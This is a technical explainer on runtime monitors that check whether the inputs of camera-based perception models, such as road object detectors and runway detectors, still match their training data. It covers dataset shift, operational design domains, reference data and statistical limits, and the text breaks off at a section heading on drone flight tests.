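# Runtime monitors for the data distribution of learned perception systems

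## Why a perception model's inputs are checked while it runs

A perception model is a trained model that turns sensor data, such as camera images, radar returns or lidar point clouds, into a description of which objects are in the surroundings and where they are. Cars, drones and mobile robots use such models, and aerospace researchers are testing them for camera-guided landing. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm when a stated condition no longer holds. Some monitors track the distribution of the incoming data, meaning how often different kinds of input occur, such as frames that are dark, show rain or contain a cyclist. They compare current sensor data with the data engineers used to train and test the model.

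### What a measured accuracy refers to

Engineers train a perception model on labelled examples. People draw a box around every car and pedestrian in thousands of images, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match those boxes. The engineers keep some labelled images out of training and use them to test the model's accuracy. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that the training and test images usually come from one large dataset and so follow the same distribution. A good test result therefore shows that the model works on new images similar to its training images, but the model may be less accurate where the robot is deployed.

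The mathematics makes the dependence explicit. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the expected error of a classifier f as

R = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

where x is an input, y the correct answer, and L equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The term p(x, y) is the probability density of meeting that input together with that answer. Testing estimates R by averaging L over the test images. Since p sits inside the integral, the same model can have a different error rate under a different p, with no parameter changed. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of day frames and 60% of night frames. On a test set with one night frame in ten it scores 91.5%. On a vehicle that does half its driving after dark it scores 77.5%.

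Measured losses can be larger than that. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images and tested them in other conditions without further training. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that aren't there. YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, scored 0.68 in clear weather, 0.69 in fog, 0.52 in both rain and snow, and 0.32 at night. The clear and bad-weather images come from two different datasets, so differences in cameras, places and labelling habits may account for part of the loss. The fog result matters as much as the night result because it shows that a change any driver would notice doesn't always lower a detector's score.

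Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise types of terrain and land use in aerial images. It correctly classified 98.2% of held-out images, but 84.4% of images from a second collection with equivalent categories.

### Why the errors are silent

A perception model returns an answer for any image of the right size, including one that it has no basis for interpreting. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four ways for an object detector to be wrong: it can miss an object, report one that does not exist, assign the wrong class, or give the wrong size. Identifying these errors directly requires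 correct labels for the scene, which a moving car does not have. A monitor therefore has to use indirect evidence, such as a second sensor, the laws of motion, the previous frames, the model's internal computations or the input distribution. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, describe changes in the data as a stand-in for accuracy where correct labels are missing.

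A model's own confidence is sometimes a poor substitute for checking its inputs. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifiers labeled about 4,000 of these as a digit with a probability of 0.95 or more. In the road results, Mahin and colleagues found that the confidence of their YOLO detectors closely matched the actual rate of correct boxes in every condition. But that comparison leaves out the objects a detector misses, which have no box and therefore no confidence score. At night, YOLO11m's precision on people (the share of its "person" boxes that were correct) fell only from 0.75 to 0.74, while its recall (the share of real people it found) fell from 0.55 to 0.36.

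*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an input looks valid at the pixel level and the model produces a confident output, but its internal representation lacks the features it normally relies on.

### Kinds of shift

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "dataset shift" to mean any difference in the joint distribution p(x, y) between training and use. This distribution can be written as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y), and most named kinds of shift correspond to a change in one factor while the other stays fixed.

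Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the correct answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Covariate shift can also occur when a lens blurs, a camera mount vibrates, or a car designed for American roads is exported to Britain.

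Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. In the standard example, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. Similarly, a cycling event fills familiar streets with cyclists who look like any other cyclists. Accuracy can still fall, because the best dividing line between two overlapping classes depends on how common each one is, and a trained model keeps the line that suited the old proportions.

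Semantic shift is a change in what a scene contains, rather than in how the sensor renders it. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the examples of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes, and a truck lying on its side. If a model has no class for dogs, and so cannot give a correct answer, they call a dog crossing the road a "novelty" instead. Other researchers count new classes as semantic shift too, and Hodge and colleagues extend the term to any change in the labels. A "semantic shift" alarm can therefore mean different things in different products.

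The relation between input and correct answer can also change, which is called concept shift or concept drift. For example, an airport may permanently close a runway but not yet have painted closure marks on it. The camera image on approach is the same as last week's, but "usable runway" is now the wrong answer. Because p(y|x) has changed and p(x) has not, comparing inputs cannot reveal the change, and detecting it requires new labels or outside information.

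Real changes are seldom this pure. Dusk darkens the image and also alters how many pedestrians are about.

### Permitted, familiar and correctly handled inputs

Monitoring is harder because the inputs a system is allowed to receive, the inputs that resemble its training data, and the inputs it gets right are not all the same.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses an ODD for a runway detector that requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out. The training distribution covers the kinds of input that the source of the training data would produce, and an input unlike these is out-of-distribution. The model scope,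 a term from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), is the set of inputs for which the model's output is correct. It is specific to one model, and retraining changes it.

None of these regions necessarily contains another. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against their approach cone and found that only 7,868 (64%) lay inside it. They removed the rest, which fell outside the ODD, before training. Training data also commonly underrepresents parts of the ODD. For example, the ODD of a European car includes every European traffic sign, but some of those signs hardly appear in the training images.

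The same experiment shows that the ODD differs from the model scope, because the trained detector sometimes failed within the stated conditions and was often right outside them. It made an error in about 20% of the 2,212 test images. Images inside the approach cone that it got wrong made up 15.6% of the whole test set, and images outside the cone that it got right made up 15.9%.

A network can also misclassify familiar inputs and correctly classify unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues examined a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and found that it misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set. They then brightened the test images in steps, and accuracy fell from 0.94 on the originals to 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38. After the first step, the images already looked different from the training data, but the network still classified four in five correctly. Nothing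 in the sequence marks where the training distribution ends, so whoever builds a monitor has to choose that point, which determines how many usable inputs the monitor will reject.

### Three checks on one camera

A monitor might check a forward-facing camera that delivers ten frames a second. It computes a single number, called a score, from each frame. Here the score is mean brightness, the average of all pixel values on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. The monitor also holds reference data, a fixed sample of frames from the training or held-out set. In this example, the score averages 120 in the reference data and nearly always lies between 70 and 170.

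A monitor with a hard limit checks each frame separately against a fixed range. For example, engineers might allow any brightness value from 20 to 235. If the car enters an unlit tunnel and a frame scores 12, that frame alone triggers the alarm.

At dusk, the last 64 frames have an average brightness of 90, but each frame is within the limits and would look ordinary on its own. A drift test compares this window of recent frames with the reference data and raises an alarm if chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The alarm is evidence that the distribution has changed, but the change may be too small to matter. With enough frames, a test can detect a shift of one brightness level, which is unlikely to affect any detector.

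A deviation bound limits how large the change can be. Suppose engineers have found that the detector stays accurate enough as long as average brightness shifts by no more than 25 levels. The monitor estimates from the dusk frames that brightness has shifted by 30 levels, plus or minus 6. Since the shift may well exceed 25, the monitor can no longer confirm that it is within the limit and raises an alarm. If the limit were 40 levels, the same frames would still fail the drift test but would satisfy the bound.

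All three checks inherit the weakness of the score. A dog on the road leaves mean brightness almost exactly where it was.

### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

Whether a monitor has raised a false alarm or missed one depends on which condition it is supposed to signal. If a dark tunnel triggers an alarm but the detector still finds the car ahead, the alarm is correct as a signal of unusual brightness but false as a signal of detector failure. Safety engineers who judge a monitor by its effect on the whole system therefore measure two other quantities. The availability cost is the share of inputs that the monitor rejects even though the model is right. The residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and no alarm sounds.

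Wider limits reduce false alarms but usually increase missed detections. Even a low false alarm rate can produce frequent alarms, because cameras capture many frames. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one frame in a thousand does so 36 times an hour.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between a change and the alarm. Cheng and colleagues stress that a vehicle keeps moving during the delay, so a correct alarm can still come too late for braking to prevent a collision. A US investigation of Tesla's degradation detection concerns whether it warns drivers in time. For tests on a window of inputs, Almansour and Tonguz split the delay into the time needed to collect the inputs and the time needed to compute the result. Collecting the inputs can take up most of the delay. At ten frames a second, a window of 64 frames takes 6.4 seconds to fill, and a car at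 100 km/h covers about 180 metres in that time. A window of 16 frames cuts the distance to about 45 metres, but smaller windows generally detected fewer of the shifts in their experiments.

### Where the checks came from

Hard limits come from the engineering of dependable systems, where a simple, separately built component guards a complicated one. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) places monitors within the older practice of fault detection, isolation and recovery, familiar from avionics. There, engineers start from a hazard and derive a rule that a sensor can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit a person. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. This works because the laser reading relates directly to the hazard,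 but no one can write a comparable rule for recognizing a pedestrian from raw pixels.

Statisticians have long had tests for whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution, and methods for finding when a sequence changes. The study of how such changes affect trained classifiers has gone by many names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected half a dozen terms for dataset shift alone, and found conflicting definitions of covariate shift, in one case within a single paper.

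Machine learning researchers mostly began by looking for scores that would separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, one input at a time. These scores were often computed from a network's outputs or internal values. Rabanser and colleagues drew more on statistics and compared several methods for detecting shift. The best one used a pre-trained classifier to reduce each image to fewer numbers, then applied a statistical test for a difference between two samples.

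In 2026, Dario and colleagues judged that research on monitoring the ODD, the training distribution and the model scope had "largely evolved in isolation", partly because each community started from a different definition of correct operation. A braking rule has a written specification, but for a vision model, according to the 2019 survey, the labelled data commonly serve as the specification. Any gap or mistake in those data therefore carries over into the standard the monitor applies.

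## Checking the training data and building a reference from them

Engineers can find many such gaps and mistakes before they build a monitor. They write down the conditions in which the system should work, check the training data against them, and choose one or more scores to compute from each input. They then compute these scores on data held out from training and store a summary of the results. The monitor later compares live inputs with this summary. One public set of runway images illustrates most of these steps and several ways they go wrong.

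### Stating the conditions as numbers

The Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD) dataset contains images of runways from the viewpoint of an approaching aircraft. Most are synthetic, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, also included hand-labelled images from real landing footage. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, used the dataset to work out how to state the operational design domain (ODD) of a runway detector.

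The researchers began with six measurements that determine the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. Each has a permitted range, and together the ranges define the approach cone. The ODD also requires standard runway markings and a single runway that is fully in view. The researchers limited it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which they used to render the synthetic images, could not produce bad weather or realistic nights.

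Engineers have to translate conditions such as approach angle and weather into properties of images, because a camera doesn't measure them directly. For the approach cone they can use geometry, since the aircraft's position and the camera's focal length determine where the runway can appear in the image. Weather is harder to translate. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it as brightness and contrast, with a range and a distribution for each, and they want a stated rationale for every such translation. Brightness can be a weak indicator of weather, because dusk, a dirty lens and a dark forest all make images darker.

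Developers of self-driving cars usually describe an ODD through scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) instead proposes explicit parameters for aviation, along with categories for the data a system can encounter in operation. Parameters suit a monitor better than scenarios because a program can check them one by one.

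### The audit of the LARD images

Each image in the LARD data set comes with the airport and runway, the aircraft's position and orientation, and an estimated time of day. Dario and colleagues compared the position and orientation with the six permitted ranges and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images (64%) were inside the approach cone. The other 4,344 were outside at least one range.

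A coverage check alone would not have revealed this. Cappi and colleagues had plotted the aircraft positions in the training set and found that they spanned the whole cone. A training set can cover the permitted region and still contain thousands of images outside it, so auditors have to look for images that should not be there as well as for gaps in coverage.

The 64% also refers only to geometry. LARD doesn't record weather or lighting for each image, so Dario and colleagues treated the approach cone as the whole ODD. The risk is small here because the image tool cannot render rain. With ordinary road video, missing weather and lighting records would leave part of the ODD unchecked.

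The result of an audit depends on the wording of the ODD, which can change. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the cone because the original sampling had produced unrealistic landings.

| Measurement | Cone in Cappi and colleagues | Cone in Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.15 to 5.6 km | 0.28 to 6 km |
| Vertical angle of the path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
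| Sideways angle of the path | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll (wings tilted) | up to 10° | up to 30° beyond 4.5 km, 15° beyond 2.5 km, then 10° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 10° | up to 24° beyond 2.5 km, then 18.5° |

The two groups measure distance from slightly different points on the runway, but an image taken 5 km out with the wings tilted by 20° still breaks the older limits and satisfies the newer ones. Whenever engineers revise the ODD, they have to repeat the audit and rebuild the reference, or the monitor will enforce conditions that no longer apply.

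Bougacha and colleagues also label a band of images just outside the cone as "Extended ODD". They rendered the same aircraft positions with several map services and flight simulators, which put the runways in slightly different places. If an aircraft is near the edge of the cone, this difference can change whether its image counts as inside or outside.

### Choosing what to measure

A monitor can use a score only if engineers can compute it the same way for the reference data and for live inputs, which rules out much of what an audit can use. Cappi and colleagues used labels to compare training and test images by the runway's position in the image, the shape of the box around it and the share of the image the box filled. In flight, the monitor has no labels, only the detector's own boxes, which may be wrong. The metadata also differed between their synthetic images, which came with the distance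 to the runway, and their real images, which came only with the time left until landing.

Metadata from other instruments, such as position, speed or time of day, relate most directly to the ODD. Image statistics require only the image. Dario and colleagues used four of them: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Internal features are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Unlike brightness, they can reflect what an image contains. However, they are specific to one version of one network, so engineers have to recompute the reference features after retraining, but not the image statistics.

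Cappi and colleagues also ranked the features of a runway picture by how much they should matter to a detector. The four-sided outline and the main markings are essential, the control tower and taxiways are helpful, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. Image statistics don't follow this ranking. Snow on the fields around a cleared runway changes the brightness and saturation of most of the picture, while a worn-off runway number barely affects either.

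The reference images also have to be processed the same way as the live images. The Google images carry a watermark, which Cappi and colleagues expect users to remove by cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom. If the reference kept those strips, its edge statistics would include lettering that doesn't appear in images from an aircraft camera. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* that compressing parts of a dataset differently can itself shift the distribution. The same kind of shift can arise between a reference made from lightly compressed files and a live camera with stronger compression.

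This problem is larger with a synthetic reference. A monitor with a purely synthetic reference may flag every real photograph as unusual because it is a photograph. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison of synthetic and real images to future work, and Dario and colleagues tested their monitors only on synthetic images.

### Holding out data the model has not seen

Training fits a network to its training images, which partly shapes the features it computes for them. Training images of one class often end up closer together than new images of the same class. Guérin and colleagues' photo classifier may be an example, since its error rate was 0.25% on its training images but about 6% on unaltered test images. The last layer of features determines the classifier's answer, so those features were evidently less well separated for the test images.

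A monitor can raise too many false alarms if engineers set its threshold using training frames. Suppose it measures how far a frame's features lie from the average for the training images, and engineers set the alarm at a distance that only 1% of training frames exceed. If 5% of ordinary new frames exceed it, the monitor will raise five times as many false alarms as they planned, although nothing in the surroundings has changed. They could have found the true rate in advance by using features from held-out frames.

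In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues built a feature monitor from training images, using only the detector's correct detections. They also took the four image statistics from training images, but that matters less because brightness is computed without the network.

Holding out frames at random does not work for video. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the next in the reference. The network has then been trained on almost the same picture, so the "unseen" features look like training features and test accuracy comes out too high. This problem, called leakage, can also affect still images. Dario and colleagues judged pictures of the same runway too similar to split at random, so they trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and held out 1,458 images of 5 others. Bougacha and colleagues went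 further and assigned whole airports to either training or testing, about half to each.

Road datasets have the same weakness. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test recordings often cover the same places. Models that build maps from sensor data performed significantly worse once researchers split the recordings by location. Other researchers looked for leaks between training and test data with perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. If an image in the reference has nearly the same code as one in the training set, engineers should move or delete one of them.

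### How exact a reference is

Engineers can store the reference in several forms. Dario and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two shape parameters, to each of their four image statistics and took cut-off values from it. This takes very little memory, but the result is wrong wherever the real data don't follow the curve. Keeping the sorted scores is more cautious. They give the empirical distribution function Fₙ(x), the share of the n reference scores that are no larger than x.

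Another sample from the same source would give a slightly different Fₙ. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far Fₙ can stray from F, the distribution function of the source:

P( maxₓ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69, and ε = √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.014. If 30% of the reference frames have a brightness of 100 or less, the true share in the source is between 28.6% and 31.4%. The bound holds for all brightness values at once and for a distribution of any shape. Halving ε takes four times as many frames. To make the bound hold for four scores together, an engineer can divide δ by four, which raises ε only to 0.016.

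The DKW bound is least useful at the extremes, where many monitors have their limits. If engineers set a limit that 1% of the reference scores exceed, the DKW inequality alone cannot rule out that 2.4% of the source exceeds it. For a single limit fixed in advance, an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion is much tighter, about 0.2 percentage points either way.

The inequality also assumes that scores are independent, but scores from frames of the same video or images of the same runway are not. The 1,458 images that Dario and colleagues held out would give an error of 0.036 if their scores were independent, but they show only five runways. If all images of a runway had the same score, the sample would amount to five values and the error would be 0.61, which is too large to be useful. The right figure lies between these two and depends on the score. Brightness in the LARD images probably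 varies more with the surrounding terrain than with the aircraft's exact position, so the number of runways matters a lot. Engineers working with video should likewise consider the number of separate drives or places before the number of frames.

Even a perfect sample represents only the source it was drawn from. For example, ten thousand independent frames from one city in summer determine that city's summer brightness distribution to within 0.014, but they give no guarantee about other places in winter.

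### Rare conditions

If 1% of a 10,000-frame reference shows snow, the reference for snow has only 100 frames, and its error is 0.14, compared with 0.014 for the full reference. Ten frames of snow at night would give an error of 0.43. Five kinds of weather, four of lighting and three of road make 60 combinations, so 10,000 frames spread evenly leave about 167 for each, with an error of roughly 0.11. Reaching 0.014 in every combination would take 600,000 independent frames.

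Using a single reference for all conditions avoids the small samples that come from splitting the data by condition, but it can make a permitted condition look abnormal. If snow makes up 0.5% of the reference and snow frames are the brightest, a monitor that rejects the brightest 1% will reject all of them, even if the ODD includes snow and the detector handles it well.

A reference can have little data where errors are most dangerous. Cappi and colleagues found only a few LARD images in which the runway fills much of the picture. These images are from closest to touchdown, and the researchers wanted the shortage investigated further.

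Engineers can collect more data in rare conditions, generate such data in a simulator, or remove a condition from the ODD, as Cappi and colleagues did with bad weather. They can also keep a separate reference for each condition, but then the monitor needs another source of information, such as a rain sensor or a clock, to choose the right reference.

Collecting extra snow data gives the reference a larger share of snow than the road has. This does no harm when a monitor checks single frames against limits, but a drift test compares proportions and will report a difference on an ordinary winter day. The mismatch can be large, as with the aircraft positions in LARD 2.0. Bougacha and colleagues drew these uniformly from the whole permitted range, ten per runway in each of three distance bands, although their generator also accepts recorded flight paths. Real aircraft mostly fly near the middle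 of the cone, so a drift test on position would raise an alarm on normal approaches. Engineers therefore need to weight the reference to match expected use, or keep one sample for coverage and another for proportions.

### Checking each new batch

Training sets grow as engineers add data from new places, seasons and sensors. A faulty batch can train errors into the model. If it also enters the reference, the monitor will classify the fault as normal. Engineers can automate most of the checks that prevent this.

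Missing values are dangerous when a script treats them as real ones. If it reads an empty weather field as "clear", rainy frames will count towards the clear-weather reference. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of a strict rule that requires a dataset to contain at least 10,000 images and every image to have its labels. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 labelled fails because the other 1,500 are not labelled.

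Range checks compare each value with a fixed limit. In one example, a pedestrian in the dataset may be at most 70% hidden, so 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. Some checks test physical plausibility. Bougacha and colleagues discarded images in which the camera was inside a hillside or below the ground, and others in which the runway markings were missing. They planned to have roughly 30,000 images from each of five sources but ended with about 110,000 in total, ranging from around 18,000 from Bing Maps to 26,000 from Flight Simulator. Cleaning had changed the mix of sources, so engineers should check the proportions again after they discard images.

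A batch can also have the wrong mix of images even when each image is fine. Suppose a set of 50,000 frames contains 12% night driving, and a new batch of 4,000 contains 3%. Adding the batch lowers the share only to 11.3%, which is easy to overlook, but after ten such batches the share is 8%. Comparing each batch with the stated proportions and with the previous version of the dataset reveals the shift in the first batch. TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool included in a review by Abbaspour and colleagues, computes such statistics, compares the data with a list of expected fields and values, and checks for drift between versions.

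If engineers add snow scenes to the training data and retrain the model, they should also rebuild the reference. Otherwise, the monitor will keep rejecting snow that the new model can handle. Rebuilding the reference automatically from the latest driving data is risky, however, because if a lens fogs slowly, the reference would come to include fogged images and the monitor would accept them.

### From unclear requirements to standards

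These steps assume that someone has specified how much night, rain or snow the data should contain. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues found that practitioners often had no such figure. The team interviewed ten people, including developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at five companies in fields such as driving automation and telecommunications, and two were academic researchers with industry experience. The team sorted 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors into 17 challenges in six groups, and discussed the themes with 13 researchers from industry and academia.

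Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for variety or criteria for when a dataset is complete. One, who worked on automated driving, asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another was required to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant in practice. Without a measure of variety, the interviewees could not say which data were lacking, so they also had trouble using monitors to find new training data. Data selection often followed undocumented habits. Five interviewees found little help in the safety standards their companies used. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, gives failure rates for hardware but prescribes a process for software.

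The sample is small, and company contacts proposed the interviewees, so the counts don't show how common each problem was in the industry. The study is better evidence of which problems existed when carmakers had no standard for training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe it as treating a dataset much like a safety-critical component. Developers write requirements for the dataset, design it, build it, verify it against the requirements, validate it for its intended use and maintain it while the system operates. Maintenance includes watching for drift and updating the data. The specification also lists properties a dataset should have, including completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the operational design domain includes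 night, and splitting consecutive video frames between the training and test sets violates independence.

The developer still has to supply the numbers. One requirement in Abbaspour and colleagues' worked example is a test set of at least 2,200 real frames, but 2,200 frames of one sunny street would meet it. A better requirement would specify how many separate drives are needed for each condition. The DKW inequality can help set that number once someone has listed the conditions.

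Aviation rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. The notice sets out detailed specifications in response to a section of the EU's AI Act that, among other things, requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. In June 2026, EASA also released a third issue of its concept paper on AI and invited comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

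In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) says developers should control how they collect, select and label data, and should be able to show that the data are of good quality and representative. It suggests that, before discussing detailed routes to approval, authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment. EASA's guidance also requires the ODD to frame the selection, collection and preparation of the data. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools or methods for meeting these objectives. Each developer therefore has to choose its own scores, sample sizes and tests, and defend them to the regulator.

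## Hard limits on sensor values and operating conditions

Fixed limits on measured values are the simplest way to enforce an ODD. Some follow from physics and need no training data, while others come from experts or from the training images.

### Checks on the sensor itself

Before a monitor compares an image with the training data, it can check whether the sensor is working. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative lidar distance or an altitude below the terrain. A timing check measures the gap between frames. If a camera should produce a frame every 100 milliseconds, engineers might set an alarm to trigger after 250 milliseconds without a new one. In that time, a car at 100 km/h travels about 7 metres while relying on an outdated image.

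A frozen camera is harder to notice because frames keep arriving on time. Sensor noise makes two real frames differ in at least a few pixels, even when nothing moves. A monitor can therefore compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the pixels, for each frame and raise an alarm after several identical checksums in a row. The check fails if software stamps the current time onto each stale image, because the stamp changes the checksum. It can also cause a false alarm when bright sun turns every pixel white.

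Rate limits catch jumps in a reading that the vehicle could not have produced. If a speed reading falls from 100 to 60 km/h between two frames 0.1 seconds apart, the car would have had to brake at about 11 g, and tyres can provide only about 1 g. Brightness has no such physical limit and can change completely within a frame or two at the end of a tunnel, so engineers would have to set its rate limit from recorded drives.

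A monitor can compare two sensors that measure the same quantity. Suppose the errors in a drone's satellite-based height and laser altimeter readings are independent, with standard deviations of 3 metres and 0.5 metres. The difference between the readings then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3.04 metres, so a limit of 9 metres will rarely cause a false alarm. An alarm means that the sensors disagree, but finding out which one is wrong takes a third reading.

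A sharp, punctual image of a street in a blizzard passes all of these checks.

### Operating conditions as rules

Ducoffe and colleagues derived the original landing cone from aeronautical standards. It sets six ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation. In the version that Dario and colleagues monitored, for example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10°. In flight, satellite navigation would supply the position, and inertial sensors would supply the orientation. If any of the six values is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the detector runs.

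Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify monitors of this kind. The rule consists of twelve comparisons, two for each range. Engineers can read each one, test it with values just inside and just outside the boundary, or prove that the code follows the specification for all inputs. The detector has no written rule to check this way. However, verifying the monitor's rule doesn't establish that the navigation data are correct or that the detector works inside the cone.

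In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues automated most of the work of turning a written ODD into a running monitor. Engineers enter the ranges in a modelling tool, which exports them as a text file. A script translates the file into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of sensor data, and creates one alarm condition for each boundary. Their drone's ODD allows heights from 20 to 50 metres, with warnings at 25 and 45. If the drone climbs at 2 metres per second, the upper warning comes 2.5 seconds before the limit.

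Engineers still had to match each ODD parameter to the right sensor value by hand, which is easy to get wrong. The ODD gives the drone's height above the ground in metres, but the flight log recorded altitude above sea level in millimetres. In the generated rule, the limits of 20 and 50 became 200 and 230, which fits ground 180 metres above sea level. At an airfield 150 metres above sea level, the same rule would accept heights of 50 to 80 metres above the ground, and testing the code against its own limits would not reveal the error.

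Values near a boundary need some tolerance. Bougacha and colleagues note that when an aircraft rolls and then pitches, its yaw relative to the runway also changes, so a combination of permitted rotations can end up slightly outside the cone. Their "Extended ODD" band reaches to twice the permitted limits. A detector they trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this band. Adding the band to the training data raised this to 7,808. Engineers can therefore train a detector somewhat beyond the monitor's limits, so that a small navigation error at the boundary does less harm.

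### Limits taken from the training images

An expert can suggest a sensible maximum speed, but few people could say how much entropy an image should have. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) took limits on image properties like entropy from the training images instead. Dario and colleagues took the four image properties in their runway monitor from this method, which scales each property to between 0 and 1.

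For brightness, the program divides the average grey value by 255. For saturation, it converts the image to a colour system that separates hue, saturation and brightness, and averages the saturation values. Entropy depends on the share p(i) of pixels that have grey value i:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

The program divides the entropy H by 8, its maximum for 256 grey values. A uniformly grey image scores 0, and an image that uses all 256 values equally often scores 1. Torens and colleagues use entropy as a substitute for contrast, which has no standard formula. It is an imperfect substitute, since a chessboard of pure black and white has the highest possible contrast but an entropy of only 1 bit, or 0.125 after scaling. The edge value is the share of pixels where a Laplace filter gives a result of at least 25. The filter measures how strongly each pixel differs from its neighbours.

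The next step is to fit a beta distribution to the scores of all training images. This curve covers only values from 0 to 1, and its density is proportional to x^(a−1) (1−x)^(b−1). One simple way to choose a and b uses the mean m and variance v of the scores:

a = m (m(1−m)/v − 1)

b = (1−m) (m(1−m)/v − 1)

Suppose a camera's frames have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of about 20. After scaling, m is 0.47 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so a is about 18 and b is about 20. To exclude the darkest 0.5% and the brightest 0.5% of frames, engineers would set the brightness limits at about 69 and 172.

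Limits like these reject some normal images by design. Suppose the limits on each of the four properties exclude 1% of normal images, and the monitor rejects an image if any property is out of range. The monitor then rejects 4% of normal images if no image fails on more than one property, or 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% if the properties are independent. At ten frames a second, either rate is about 24 frames a minute. These figures roughly double if engineers exclude 1% at each end of a property's range instead of 1% in total.

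Engineers could keep the total at or below 1% by letting each property exclude only 0.25% of images. But only about 16 of Dario and colleagues' 6,410 training images would lie beyond the limits for each property, so the position of those limits would depend heavily on how well the curve fits the most extreme values.

Actual rejection rates can be much higher than calculated. The runway monitor of Dario and colleagues, with cut-offs of around 1%, rejected about 19% of unaltered test images. One likely reason is that its limits came from images of 22 runways, while the test images showed 79 other runways with different surroundings.

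### Flight tests on a drone

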